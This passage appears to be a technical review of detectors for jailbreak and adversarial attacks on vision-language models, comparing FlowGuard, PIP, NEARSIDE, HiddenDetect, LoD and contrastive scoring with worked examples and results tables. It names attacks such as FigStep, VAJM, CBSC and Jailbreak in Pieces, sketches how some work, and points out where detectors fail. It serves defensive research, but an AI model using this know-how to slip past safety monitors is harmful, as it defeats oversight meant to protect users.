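FlowGuard flags inputs that score above 0.5. If the expected number of splits is 10, an input isolated after 5 splits scores 0.71, and one that needs 12 scores 0.44. The forest gives high scores to rare inputs of any kind, so FlowGuard can also flag an input whose text and image agree unusually well.

FlowGuard uses only the model's output probabilities, not its attention, hidden states or weights, although the paper's title refers to "internal" information. It changes the model's input and infers something about fusion from how the output changes.

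### A worked example in bits

Suppose the reply must begin with "It", "Which" or "The". In the attack, the question "How does this one end?" without an image produces the reply "Which book?". An image of the book's cover with a neutral prompt produces "The image shows…", and the question and cover together produce "It ends with…". In the benign case, the text alone and the image alone each make "It" the most likely first word. All the probabilities are invented.

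| | Benign input | Compositional attack |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only prediction | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 |
| Image-only prediction | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 |
| Joint prediction | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Joint confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Visual uniqueness $U_v$ | 0.33 | 3.54 |
| Text uniqueness $U_t$ | 0.33 | 3.54 |
| Redundancy $R$ | 1 | 0.33 |
| Synergy $S$ | 0.80 | 0 |

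For the attack, visual uniqueness is:

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.05}+0.05\log_2\frac{0.05}{0.9}+0.05\log_2\frac{0.05}{0.05}\approx 3.54$$

The joint entropy is 0.57 bits in both columns. In the benign case, each single-modality prediction has an entropy of 1.37 bits, so combining them removes 0.80 bits of uncertainty. In the attack, all three entropies are 0.57 bits, so combining the modalities removes none. Any score computed from the joint prediction alone, such as maximum probability or entropy, is the same in both columns, but all four of FlowGuard's numbers differ.

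### What partial information decomposition measures

FlowGuard's terms come from partial information decomposition (PID), which divides up the information that two sources give about a target. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, write it as follows for a visual source $X_V$, a language source $X_L$ and a target $Y$:

$$I(X_V,X_L;Y)=R+U_V+U_L+S$$

The left side is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing the sources reduces uncertainty about the target. Redundant information, $R$, is available from either source. $U_V$ and $U_L$ are each available from one source only, and synergistic information, $S$, requires both. For example, suppose a staircase light is on when exactly one of its two switches is up and off otherwise, and each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. Only the two positions together give any information about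 the light, and they determine it completely, so all the information is synergistic and $S$ is 1 bit.

The information from each source alone must also add up:

$$I(X_V;Y)=R+U_V\qquad\qquad I(X_L;Y)=R+U_L$$

That makes three equations for four unknowns, so PID needs a further definition of what counts as redundant. Even with a definition, estimating the terms requires the joint distribution, over many inputs, of variables with thousands of dimensions. FlowGuard has only one input and three predictions, so Yeon and colleagues use proxies and don't claim to compute PID.

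The proxies differ from PID in ways that the names hide. PID's four terms can't be negative and they add up to a total, but FlowGuard's $S$ can be negative and its four numbers don't add up to anything. Its visual uniqueness is also closer to a sum of two PID terms. If $P_t$ were the true prediction from text averaged over all possible images, the mean of $U_v$ over many inputs would be:

$$I(X_V;Y\mid X_L)=U_V+S$$

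Of FlowGuard's terms, synergy differs most from the PID quantity it is named after. In the worked attack, the model answers "It" only when it has both the text and the image. PID would call this synergy, but FlowGuard's $S$ is zero. In the benign case, where the text and image separately suggest the same word, $S$ is 0.80. "Entropy reduction" would be a better name for $S$.

Wu and colleagues estimated PID itself for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the main model in FlowGuard's tests. They averaged the hidden states at the image positions and at the question positions, compressed both, and transformed them so that a formula for Gaussian variables applied. At the last layer, over six kinds of visual question, language-unique information made up about 82% of the total, vision-unique information about 6% and synergy less than 2%. By the late layers, information from the image has moved into the question's positions,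 where this method counts it as language, so the 82% doesn't mean that LLaVA ignored the pictures. The low figure for synergy is not evidence against FlowGuard's $S$, which measures something different.

### When the image should change the answer

Ordinary visual questions often need both inputs too. For example, a user might ask "What colour is the banana?" about a photograph of an unripe one. If the three possible first words are "green", "yellow" and "The", the joint prediction might again be 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The text alone favours "yellow", and adding the photograph correctly changes the prediction to "green".

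| Image-only prediction for the green banana | $U_v$ | $U_t$ | $R$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours "green": 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 3.54 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Favours "The": 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | 3.54 | 3.54 | 0.33 | 0 |

In the first row, only text uniqueness distinguishes the banana from the attack. The second row is identical to the attack and is probably more realistic. FlowGuard's image-only run doesn't include the question, and a reply to "Describe this image" is likely to begin with a word like "The" whatever the picture shows. The same would happen with the book's cover and the harmless question "Who wrote this one?"

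Yeon and colleagues tested five wordings of the neutral prompt on 1,000 images. Changing the wording moved the FlowVector by an average distance of at most 0.005. They conclude that the image's content determines the image-only prediction. But the distance would also be tiny if replies to all five prompts began with the same word for almost any image. Comparing the image-only predictions for different images under one prompt would show whether they depend on the image.

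FlowGuard can still work in such cases, because its forest learns what is normal from real questions. VQAv2 pairs many questions with two similar pictures that call for different answers, so the benign data includes many images that contradict a text-only guess. FlowGuard lowered accuracy on held-out VQAv2 questions only from 79.4% to 77.1%, so it clearly doesn't flag most questions that depend on the image. However, because the benign data includes so many of these images, high uniqueness is partly normal, and a forest trained on VQAv2 would rate the worked attack as less unusual than the table suggests.

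A harder test would compare harmful combinations of image and text with harmless combinations of the same kind. The VLSU benchmark has both. Yeon and colleagues list its safe part among their benign data but report accuracy only for VQAv2, VizWiz and MOSSBench, none of which focuses on conflicts between image and text. VILP, whose pictures are chosen to contradict what the question suggests, would be another good source of benign inputs.

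A model's answers can also change with the input format, even when the image and text contain exactly the same information. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same questions as text, as an image of the text, and as a mixture of the two. The questions covered general knowledge, science, word problems and newly written systems of equations. Even among questions whose image the model had transcribed correctly, the share answered the same way in all three formats ranged from 6.6% to 90.7% across models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-4B, two of FlowGuard's test models, were consistent on 64.6% and 53.9% of questions respectively.

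Part of this inconsistency comes from low accuracy. The least consistent model got only 29.5% of the general-knowledge questions right as text, and its guesses could easily differ between formats. But GPT-5-mini, the most consistent model, failed in at least one format on 8.7% of the questions it could answer in another. Changing fonts, colours and resolution reduced consistency further, to at most 72.1% of questions for any model.

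van Sprang and colleagues compared final answers, usually after written reasoning, so their results don't give a false positive rate for a detector that compares first-token probabilities. They do weaken the assumption that benign inputs lead to compatible predictions. If users will upload screenshots or scanned documents, the developer should include these in the benign data, since ordinary photographs won't show how the model behaves on them.

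### FlowGuard against confidence scores

Yeon and colleagues compared FlowGuard with detectors that use only the joint run's output. The table gives averages for LLaVA-1.5-7B over three benchmarks of harmful requests (MM-SafetyBench, VLSafe and VLSU). About 67% of attempts succeeded without a defence. The last column, calculated from that figure, gives the share of those successful attempts that each detector blocked.

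| What the detector uses | FPR | ASR | Share of successful attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum confidence | 14.5% | 55.4% | 17% |
| Entropy | 13.8% | 58.7% | 12% |
| Perplexity | 11.2% | 62.1% | 7% |
| Top 100 raw scores | 8.9% | 31.5% | 53% |
| FlowGuard | 2.4% | 8.3% | 88% |

The three confidence scores did about as well as flagging inputs at random. Flagging 14.5% of inputs at random would block 14.5% of the attacks, and maximum confidence blocked 17%. Entropy and perplexity blocked a smaller share of the attacks than of the benign inputs. This comparison is the strongest evidence for FlowGuard, which beats every alternative in both columns, so a different choice of threshold can't explain its lead.

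The comparison is also uneven because the confidence detectors use one run, while FlowGuard uses three. A fairer baseline would use the entropies of all three runs without the divergences, but Yeon and colleagues don't report one. It might do well, because synergy, FlowGuard's most useful number, is calculated from exactly those three entropies.

Raw scores also retain information that the FlowVector loses. The neural network that Yeon and colleagues trained on MM-SafetyBench attacks did better on VLSafe and VLSU with raw first-token scores (AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.68) than with FlowVectors (0.61 and 0.56). On MM-SafetyBench itself, FlowVectors did slightly better, at 0.98 against 0.96. Yeon and colleagues conclude that FlowVectors are still the better choice when a detector learns from benign data alone.

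### Results by type of attack

The next table shows the results on MM-SafetyBench with LLaVA-1.5-7B. ArtPrompt hides sensitive words in pictures made of text characters, and PAIR keeps rewriting a request until it works. APGD is a pixel attack, like VAJM. CBSC encodes forbidden words with colours that the model must read from the image, and Jailbreak in Pieces combines harmless text with an image optimised to carry the harmful meaning. Llama Guard 4 is a separate safety classifier with 12 billion parameters. All columns except "share blocked" show attack success rates.

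| Attack | No defence | FlowGuard | Share blocked by FlowGuard | Llama Guard 4 | Hidden-state control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 38.2% | 3.2% | 92% | 6.2% | 24.5% |
| Many-shot (text) | 58.4% | 14.2% | 76% | 8.5% | 41.6% |
| ArtPrompt (text) | 52.0% | 9.1% | 83% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| PAIR (text) | 53.4% | 11.8% | 78% | 6.5% | 38.2% |
| FigStep (image) | 84.0% | 7.2% | 91% | 4.1% | 39.4% |
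| VAJM (image) | 51.0% | 6.1% | 88% | 11.5% | 32.5% |
| APGD (image) | 56.2% | 6.4% | 89% | 9.8% | 35.2% |
| UMK (both) | 96.0% | 8.7% | 91% | 11.5% | 52.8% |
| CBSC (both) | 94.8% | 9.1% | 90% | 20.2% | 51.6% |
| Jailbreak in Pieces (both) | 87.0% | 8.4% | 90% | 8.8% | 42.2% |

FlowGuard blocked about 90% of the successful attacks that used both modalities, but only 76% to 83% of those that used text alone. A likely reason is that FlowGuard detects unusual fusion, and a text jailbreak already works in the text-only run, so adding an unrelated image may barely change the prediction. Llama Guard 4 was better on all three text attacks, and Yeon and colleagues recommend combining FlowGuard with a defence designed for text. FlowGuard's advantage on combined attacks was larger on VLSU, where Jailbreak in Pieces succeeded in 25.1% of attempts against Llama Guard 4 and 8.9% against FlowGuard.

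The top row is harder to explain. FlowGuard blocked 92% of the plain harmful requests that would have succeeded, the highest share in the table, even though these requests are neither disguised nor deliberately split between modalities. Perhaps the first-token probabilities are unusual when the model is likely to either refuse or comply. FlowGuard may also be partly detecting the style of the input, since a request for instructions looks quite different from the short visual questions in VQAv2. The MOSSBench result counts against this second explanation, because accuracy on its harmless but dangerous-sounding requests fell by only 2.6 points. A direct test would use harmless versions of the attacks, such as a FigStep-style image that contains a recipe, or a long prompt full of harmless example dialogues.

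CIDER and MirrorCheck performed as their designs suggest. CIDER cut VAJM's success rate to 11.2%, blocking 78% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. This is close to the detection rate Xu and colleagues found in their own tests. Neither method did much against many-shot prompts, which still succeeded about 54% of the time.

The last column of the table comes from a control in which Yeon and colleagues applied the same kind of one-class detector, an Isolation Forest, to the model's final hidden states. It blocked only 45% of successful UMK attacks and lowered accuracy on benign questions by 16.5 points on average, so FlowGuard's comparison between runs adds something that general outlier detection doesn't. The control is weaker evidence against using hidden states, because an Isolation Forest examines one dimension at a time and may perform poorly with thousands of them. In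 the contrastive-scoring experiments, the distance-based detector on LLaVA's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.99, though on an easy test.

### Which of the four numbers matter

Removing synergy lowered AUC the most on attack data, by 0.125 on VLSafe and 0.110 on VLSU. Synergy alone had an AUC above 0.88 on the attack benchmarks. Much of FlowGuard's performance therefore comes from comparing levels of uncertainty, although the entropy of the joint prediction is almost useless by itself. The information must come from the single-modality entropies or from how they relate to the joint entropy.

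To explain why the method works, Yeon and colleagues say that attacks often make the model highly confident, which defeats confidence scores, and they also associate attacks with negative synergy. An input can have both properties only if the single-modality predictions are, on average, more certain than the confident joint prediction. For example, if the joint entropy is 0.57 bits and the text-only and image-only entropies average 0.30, then $S$ is −0.27. In that case, much of the detection signal comes from the text-only and image-only runs, before any fusion takes place. Testing a detector that uses only those two entropies would measure their contribution.

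Redundancy behaved differently from the worked example. Used alone, it had an AUC of about 0.32 on VLSU, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The text-only and image-only predictions must therefore have agreed more on the attacks than on the benign inputs. Yeon and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks can preserve surface agreement while disrupting something deeper. A developer therefore shouldn't treat disagreement between the text and the image as a sign of attack by itself.

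The choice of one-class method mattered a great deal:

| One-class method, using the same four numbers | MM-SafetyBench | VLSafe | VLSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.742 | 0.591 | 0.545 |
| Autoencoder | 0.785 | 0.634 | 0.605 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.915 | 0.878 | 0.885 |

A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the benign examples, and an autoencoder learns to reconstruct them. Yeon and colleagues describe the benign FlowVectors as a compact cluster with attacks scattered around it. If so, all three methods should do reasonably well on vectors of only four numbers, so it is surprising that two of them come close to guessing on VLSU. Poor scaling could be responsible, since the uniqueness terms have no upper limit while redundancy can't exceed 1. Anyone building a similar detector should try several methods and check the scaling before trusting any of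 them.

FlowGuard needs little benign data. Its AUC was 0.865 with 100 examples and levelled off at about 0.94 with 2,000. Using ten tokens of the reply instead of one raised AUC by only 0.006. However, using three tokens caught 2.1% of the attacks that the one-token version missed, which might be worth the extra time for inputs close to the threshold.

### False alarms and running time

FlowGuard reduced accuracy by an average of 2.4 points across VQAv2, VizWiz and MOSSBench, the smallest drop of any defence tested. Llama Guard 4 reduced it by an average of 3.0 points. FlowGuard's advantage came from MOSSBench, whose questions sound dangerous but are harmless. Llama Guard 4 lowered accuracy on that benchmark from 82.1% to 74.8%, although it caused smaller drops than FlowGuard on VQAv2 and VizWiz.

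The reported FPR is also 2.4%, which looks too low, because accuracy normally falls by less than the FPR. The calculation that earlier gave an FPR of just over 4% for VizWiz gives about 2.9% for VQAv2 and 3.2% for MOSSBench. An operator should probably plan for 3% to 4% on data like this.

FlowGuard took about 1.3 seconds per input in Yeon and colleagues' tests, not counting the model's reply. Llama Guard 4 took 2.3 seconds, MirrorCheck 4.5 and CIDER 8.5. The times for MirrorCheck and CIDER depend heavily on the set-up. Xu and colleagues measured an extra second for CIDER, which would make it faster than FlowGuard, but Yeon and colleagues ran it with a different diffusion model. Fares and colleagues measured about 15 seconds for MirrorCheck with 50 generation steps and 1.2 seconds with 10 steps, which made detection slightly worse. An operator who already runs the model needs only two extra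 runs for FlowGuard, because the joint run is also the start of the normal reply.

### Other models

FlowGuard's results on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-4B were close to those on LLaVA, with success rates below 15% for every attack. Yeon and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with an added image encoder, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. With FlowGuard on, the nine attacks succeeded in an average of 7.9% and 10.4% of attempts, respectively. They don't report success rates without FlowGuard for these two models, so we can't calculate what share of the attacks it blocked. GPT-4.1-mini might have refused many of the requests on its own.

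The API for GPT-4.1-mini returned only the 20 most likely tokens, and Yeon and colleagues spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. This approximation can distort the uniqueness terms. For example, if the joint run gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the text-only run gives it 0.001, too little to make the top 20, the token should contribute 8.8 bits to visual uniqueness. But if the text-only run has 5% of its probability outside the top 20 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the approximation assigns the token a probability of about 0.0000005, which raises the contribution to 18.7 bits. The forest can adapt to such values if they are common in benign data, but a forest fitted to complete distributions wouldn't transfer to an API like this.

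All these models date from 2025 or earlier. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering may begin almost every reply the same way, and its first token would then contain little information. A developer could apply FlowGuard to the first token after the reasoning, but each of the three runs would have to generate its reasoning first, which would be much slower.

### What an AUC on benign data means

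AUROC compares positives with negatives, so a dataset without attacks can't have one by itself, but Yeon and colleagues list AUCs of 0.942 for VQAv2, 0.938 for MOSSBench and 0.892 for VizWiz. They most likely compared each benign set with a pool of attacks from elsewhere, though they don't specify which attacks. If so, an attack scored higher than 89% of VizWiz questions on average. This comparison doesn't show how many VizWiz questions the detector flags at its usual threshold. It also makes it hard to interpret the ablation in which removing visual uniqueness lowered the "VizWiz AUC" by 0.150.

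FlowGuard's results on the attack benchmarks are inconsistent. Its AUROC on VLSafe is 0.878 in the comparison of one-class methods, but at least 0.905 for every attack and for plain requests when these are reported separately. VLSU shows the same mismatch, with 0.885 overall and a lowest individual value of 0.911. If the detector and benign inputs were the same in both tests, the overall AUROC would be a weighted average of the individual values and couldn't be lower than all of them. The detector or the benign inputs must therefore have differed, and the lower figures are the more cautious estimate.

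No independent replication of FlowGuard seems to have appeared since it was published at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. One research group produced all its results and also set up the rival methods. A replication could start with the three-entropy detector and the safe part of VLSU, since both need only the output probabilities that FlowGuard already collects.

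## Reading attention and hidden states

FlowGuard needs only output probabilities, but an operator who has the model's weights can also examine each layer's attention weights and hidden states, which produce those probabilities. A detector that uses them often needs only one run of the model, and it can stop an input before the model writes a reply. However, attackers can also influence hidden states, as the failure of the confidence probes showed.

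### Fusion signals and harm signals

An attacker might alter the photograph of the red mug so that the model captions it "a teapot". The caption is wrong but harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse. A user might instead type a forbidden request and attach an unrelated photograph, in which case the request is harmful whatever the picture shows.

A harm signal is an internal trace of content that the model has learned to refuse. A fusion signal is a trace of how the model combined the image with the text. A detector that relies on a harm signal can catch the typed request but not the mug, because the mug produces no harm signal.

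Harm signals and fusion signals are easy to confuse because they can occur in the same vectors. In the upper layers, the last position contains information from both the image and the text. A detector that reads this position may be using the combination or just one alarming word in the text.

A crossed test would separate these possibilities. Suppose an operator forbids the model to reveal how novels end or who appears in films, but allows it to name a novel's characters and reveal how films end. The test has two images, a novel's cover and a film poster, and two questions, "How does this one end?" and "Who is in this one?" If a detector's score is just an image part $a$ plus a text part $b$, then:

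$$s(\text{cover, end})+s(\text{poster, who})=a_{\text{cover}}+a_{\text{poster}}+b_{\text{end}}+b_{\text{who}}=s(\text{cover, who})+s(\text{poster, end})$$

The forbidden combinations are on the left and the allowed ones on the right. Because the two totals are equal, this detector can't score both forbidden combinations above both allowed ones. A detector that does must be responding to the combination. None of the tests described below has this design, so even a very high score on them is not evidence that a detector measures fusion.

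### PIP: attention during an irrelevant question

In *PIP*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) describe a detector that doesn't use the user's question. It prompts the model with an irrelevant yes-or-no question about the image, such as "Is there a clock?", and records how strongly the first word of the reply attends to each visual token. They chose yes-or-no questions because these produced more regular attention patterns on clean images than counting or open questions did.

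The main model in the PIP experiments, InstructBLIP with a 7-billion-parameter language model, has 32 layers and compresses every image into 32 visual tokens. Each layer computes attention in several parallel units called heads, and PIP keeps only the largest weight across the heads for each token in each layer. A linear support vector machine uses the resulting 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers to classify each image as clean or attacked.

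Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on 5,000 photographs from COCO, a set of everyday scenes, and on copies of them attacked with a pixel budget of 8/255. On new COCO photographs, it caught 96.5% of attacks and flagged 1% of clean images. The attacked and clean images come from the same source and the question never changes, so the classifier can't succeed by recognising a dataset or a style of request. Even a decision tree that used just two of the 1,024 numbers caught 90% of attacks, though it flagged 15% of clean images.

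The same classifier caught more attacks when the perturbation was larger: 38% at 2/255, 83% at 4/255 and 98.5% at 16/255. On four versions of InstructBLIP, it also caught at least 98% of the images that another group had built to fool commercial chatbots. Its false positive rates in those tests, calculated from the reported precision, were 4% to 11%.

PIP raised more false alarms on unfamiliar photographs. On ImageNet, it flagged 10% of clean images, so with ten clean images for every attack, about half its alarms were false. Zhang and colleagues report the same 10% on COCO when the test attacks target the image encoder, but every number in that set of results matches the ImageNet set, so one may be a copying error. The change of photographs is a better explanation for the 10% than the one they give, a difference between the training and test attacks, because the attacks in a test can't affect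 how a fixed detector scores clean images. Asking three irrelevant questions and requiring all three classifiers to agree cut the ImageNet rate to 5.7%.

PIP gives an image the same score whatever the user asks about it, so it can't detect a text jailbreak or a compositional attack that uses an unaltered book cover. It uses the attention that fusion depends on to measure tampering with the image, which makes it one of the few detectors here that should catch the mug captioned as a teapot. Each new model needs its own classifier, and the method relies on every image having the same number of visual tokens.

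### NEARSIDE: projection onto an attacking direction

In *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via a Single Vector*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduced NEARSIDE, a detector that represents the difference between clean and attacked images as one direction in the model's hidden states. To build and test it, they made RADAR, a dataset of 4,000 samples for two models, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. Each sample pairs one query with a clean image and an attacked one. They kept a sample only if two automated judges agreed that the model's reply was harmless with the clean image and harmful with the attacked one.

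NEARSIDE uses the hidden state $E$ of the last input token at the language model's last layer. It averages the change in this state over $n$ training pairs, then scores a new input $x$ by how far its state extends in that direction:

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(E_{\text{attacked}}^{(i)}-E_{\text{clean}}^{(i)}\right)\qquad\qquad \text{score}(x)=\frac{E(x)\cdot D}{\lVert D\rVert}$$

The threshold is halfway between the average scores of the clean and attacked training inputs. Each model has 500 training samples and three test sets of 500, with queries from different sources. The false positive rates in the table follow from the reported precision and recall.

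| Source of test queries | LLaVA: detection rate | LLaVA: FPR | MiniGPT-4: detection rate | MiniGPT-4: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (harmful requests) | 78.2% | 9.4% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| D-corpus (derogatory sentences) | 88.4% | 0.4% | 63.2% | 1.0% |
| Harm-Data (harmful requests) | 43.0% | 1.0% | 100% | 0% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the 43% to a badly placed threshold. Lowering it would raise the detection rate to 87.6%, but the F1 score they report for that setting implies an FPR of about 7%. They also chose the setting after seeing the test scores.

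A more basic reason one threshold doesn't suit all queries is that the query itself affects the score. In training, subtracting the clean state from the attacked state removes most of the query's contribution, but in use the detector has a single input and no clean copy to subtract. Suppose hidden states have just two numbers and the normalised direction is (0.6, 0.8). With one question, an attack moves the state from (1, 0) to (4, 4), and the score rises from 0.6 to 5.6. With another question, the state for a clean image might be (8, 1), which also scores 5.6, so a threshold that catches the attack would also flag the clean image.

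In RADAR, a harmful query with a clean image counts as benign because the model replied harmlessly, so NEARSIDE detects more than harmful requests. But RADAR keeps only the attacked images that produced a harmful reply, so the direction NEARSIDE uses may reflect the perturbation, the upcoming reply or both. The tests don't show whether a perturbation that only changes a caption would move the hidden state the same way. Running NEARSIDE on PIP's attacked images would be a simple way to find out.

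Huang and colleagues also transferred the direction between models, using a linear map fitted to benign inputs. The direction from LLaVA was 78% to 97% accurate on MiniGPT-4. The direction from MiniGPT-4 was 64% to 75% accurate on LLaVA, and the detector flagged 22% to 58% of clean inputs. An operator should therefore fit the direction on the model it will protect.

### HiddenDetect: similarity to refusal words

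A safety-trained model may show signs of refusing in its middle layers even when it then complies. In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for these signs with a list of 20 words and word pieces, including "sorry", "unfortunately", "illegal" and "dangerous". They built the list from the model's refusals and from the words its layers favoured on harmful image–text prompts.

The detector takes the hidden state at the last input position in each layer and multiplies it by the matrix that normally turns the final state into scores for every word. It then compares the resulting scores $h_l$ with a vector $r$ that is 1 for the listed words and 0 for all others:

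$$F_l=\frac{h_l\cdot r}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

$F_l$ is high when the layer favours the listed words. HiddenDetect sums $F_l$ over the layers that best separate a few safe prompts from a few unsafe ones. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, these are layers 16 to 29. HiddenDetect does not train a classifier.

On LLaVA, the AUROC was 0.997 for MM-SafetyBench, 0.976 for FigStep's instructions as plain text, 0.846 for the same instructions as images, and 0.868 for XSTest, whose harmless prompts are written to sound dangerous. The AUROC depends heavily on the choice of layers. In an ablation on the FigStep images, it was 0.83 with the selected layers, 0.64 with all layers, and 0.50, which is chance level, with the remaining layers. When Jiang and colleagues increased the weights of the selected layers by 10% and 20%, the model's refusals of harmless requests with alarming words rose from 33 to 47 and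 49, respectively. This is decent evidence that these layers influence refusal.

HiddenDetect's score is a signal of harm. A photograph altered to produce a wrong caption should not push the model towards "sorry", so HiddenDetect is unlikely to flag it. The list also mixes words that express refusal with words that describe a topic, such as "criminal" and "deadly", so a harmless question about a crime novel could raise the score.

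One of the paper's findings does concern fusion. The refusal signal peaked in later layers when a jailbreak included a generated image than when it was text alone, and attacks with later peaks succeeded more often. Jiang and colleagues suggest that combining the image with the text delays the model's recognition of harm. But the detector adds up the signal across layers, so it discards most of the information about which layers the signal appeared in.

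### Learning to Detect: a harm estimate at every layer

LoD, the detector of Liang and colleagues, replaces the list of refusal words with trained classifiers. For each layer $l$, a linear classifier estimates from the hidden state $e^l$ the probability that the input is unsafe:

$$C_l(e^l)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(w_l\cdot e^l+b_l))}$$

LoD keeps the layers whose classifiers are at least 90% accurate and collects their probabilities in a vector $S$. An autoencoder trained on 320 safe inputs reconstructs $S$ as $\hat S$, and the suspicion score is the squared error $\lVert \hat S-S\rVert^2$. An unusual pattern of probabilities across layers therefore gets a high score.

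Training the layer classifiers requires no attacks, only 100 safe questions and 100 plainly harmful requests. Liang and colleagues generated the images for both groups with the same program, so the classifiers can't separate the groups by the source of the pictures. But the texts differ in more than safety, since the safe ones are short visual questions such as "Is the light vehicle tall and large?" and the harmful ones ask for instructions. The classifiers passed 90% accuracy by the fourth layer, compared with about the tenth in text-only models. Liang and colleagues think the images help the model distinguish safe from harmful inputs earlier, but a difference between questions and requests for instructions would probably also show up in early layers.

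On average, jailbreaks scored between safe inputs and plainly harmful requests, so the attacks appear to reduce the harm signal without removing it. The signal seems essential to the method, because when Liang and colleagues gave the autoencoder raw hidden states instead of probabilities, its average AUROC was between 0.15 and 0.48 on the three models. FlowGuard's control with raw hidden states also did poorly.

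### How LoD compares with detectors that don't use internal states

Liang and colleagues tested six detectors against five attacks on three models, using harmless questions from SEED-Bench as negatives. MirrorCheck, CIDER and JailGuard use only inputs and outputs. GradSafe uses gradients, which measure how much small changes in the model's weights would change its loss. Each cell gives the average AUROC over the five attacks, followed by the lowest.

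| Detector | Uses internals | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck | No | 0.55 / 0.37 | 0.49 / 0.27 | 0.58 / 0.42 |
| CIDER | No | 0.45 / 0.24 | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.42 / 0.13 |
| JailGuard | No | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.53 / 0.27 | 0.74 / 0.53 |
| GradSafe | Yes | 0.73 / 0.06 | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.75 / 0.45 |
| HiddenDetect | Yes | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.68 / 0.34 | 0.94 / 0.89 |
| LoD | Yes | 0.9999 / 0.9997 | 0.9999 / 0.9999 | 0.9999 / 0.9998 |

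Every detector that uses the model's internals has a higher average than every detector that doesn't, although GradSafe's lead over JailGuard on LLaVA is only 0.001. The same isn't true of the worst cases. On LLaVA, JailGuard's lowest AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.45 for HiddenDetect and 0.06 for GradSafe. GradSafe's lowest score was on UMK, where it ranked almost every attack below almost every harmless question. An operator who can't predict the next attack might reasonably prefer JailGuard to GradSafe on LLaVA.

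CIDER's AUROC against VAJM on LLaVA was surprisingly low, at 0.35, given that it caught about 80% of VAJM attacks in its developers' tests. The benign questions may explain this. SEED-Bench questions, like those in MM-Vet, are about their pictures, and denoising a picture can make it less similar to its question. The low figure may therefore reflect a real weakness of CIDER, but other detectors without access to internals wouldn't necessarily do as badly.

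### Why LoD's AUROC is close to 1

An AUROC of 0.9999 means that if you pair a random harmless question with a random attack, their scores are in the wrong order only about once in 10,000 pairs. Liang and colleagues explain this by showing that the reconstruction errors of harmless questions and attacks seldom overlap. This restates the result, since any AUROC near 1 means that the scores seldom overlap. It doesn't identify which property of the inputs separates them.

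The benign inputs come from SEED-Bench, which contains ordinary questions about pictures. Four of the five attacks start from harmful requests in MM-SafetyBench, and the fifth, HADES, uses its own dataset. The benign and adversarial inputs therefore differ in topic, wording and image source as well as in the attack. SEED-Bench also contains nothing like MML's decoding puzzles.

The earlier comparison of SEED-Bench with MM-Vet2 showed how much LoD's results depend on the choice of harmless questions. On LLaVA, the average reconstruction error was more than 11 times as high for MM-Vet2 as for SEED-Bench. Neither set contains attacks, so at least part of the score must reflect how unfamiliar a harmless question is. With MM-Vet2, LoD's average AUROC fell to between 0.968 and 0.982. This was still the best average on each model, but GradSafe detected MML better than LoD on all three, scoring 1.00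 to LoD's 0.89 on CogVLM.

Harmless versions of the attacks, as suggested for FlowGuard, would be a better control here too. If LoD flagged an MML puzzle that decodes to a soup recipe, it would be detecting the puzzle format. If it did not flag a VAJM image with the question about the mug's colour but flagged the same image with a harmful request, it would be relying on the harm signal. In that case LoD would be a good jailbreak detector but would miss an attack that only produces a wrong answer.

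### Contrastive scoring: nearer to benign or malicious examples?

The main weakness of one-class detectors is that they raise false alarms on unfamiliar benign inputs. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* addresses this by comparing each input with malicious examples as well as benign ones.

The method takes the hidden state of the last input token from a middle layer. To choose the layer, the researchers looked for those that most clearly separated SGXSTest's nearly identical harmless and harmful prompts. The best were layers 14 to 16 of LLaVA and 20 to 22 of Qwen2.5-VL. A small network then compresses the state, from 4,096 numbers to 256 in LLaVA's case. This network is trained to separate benign from malicious examples and to group examples by dataset.

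The detector called MCD measures how far the compressed state $z$ is from each training dataset. If dataset $d$ has mean $\mu_d$ and covariance $\Sigma_d$, the Mahalanobis distance and the score are:

$$D_M(z,d)=\sqrt{(z-\mu_d)^{\top}\Sigma_d^{-1}(z-\mu_d)}$$

$$s(x)=\min_{d\,\in\,\text{benign}}D_M(z,d)-\min_{d\,\in\,\text{malicious}}D_M(z,d)$$

A higher score means the input is relatively closer to malicious data. The covariance adjusts for how widely each dataset varies. In one dimension, suppose the benign data has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, and the malicious data has a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 1. An input at 10 is 2 standard deviations from the benign mean and 3 from the malicious mean, so its score is 2 − 3 = −1. It counts as closer to the benign data even though the malicious mean is nearer in plain distance.

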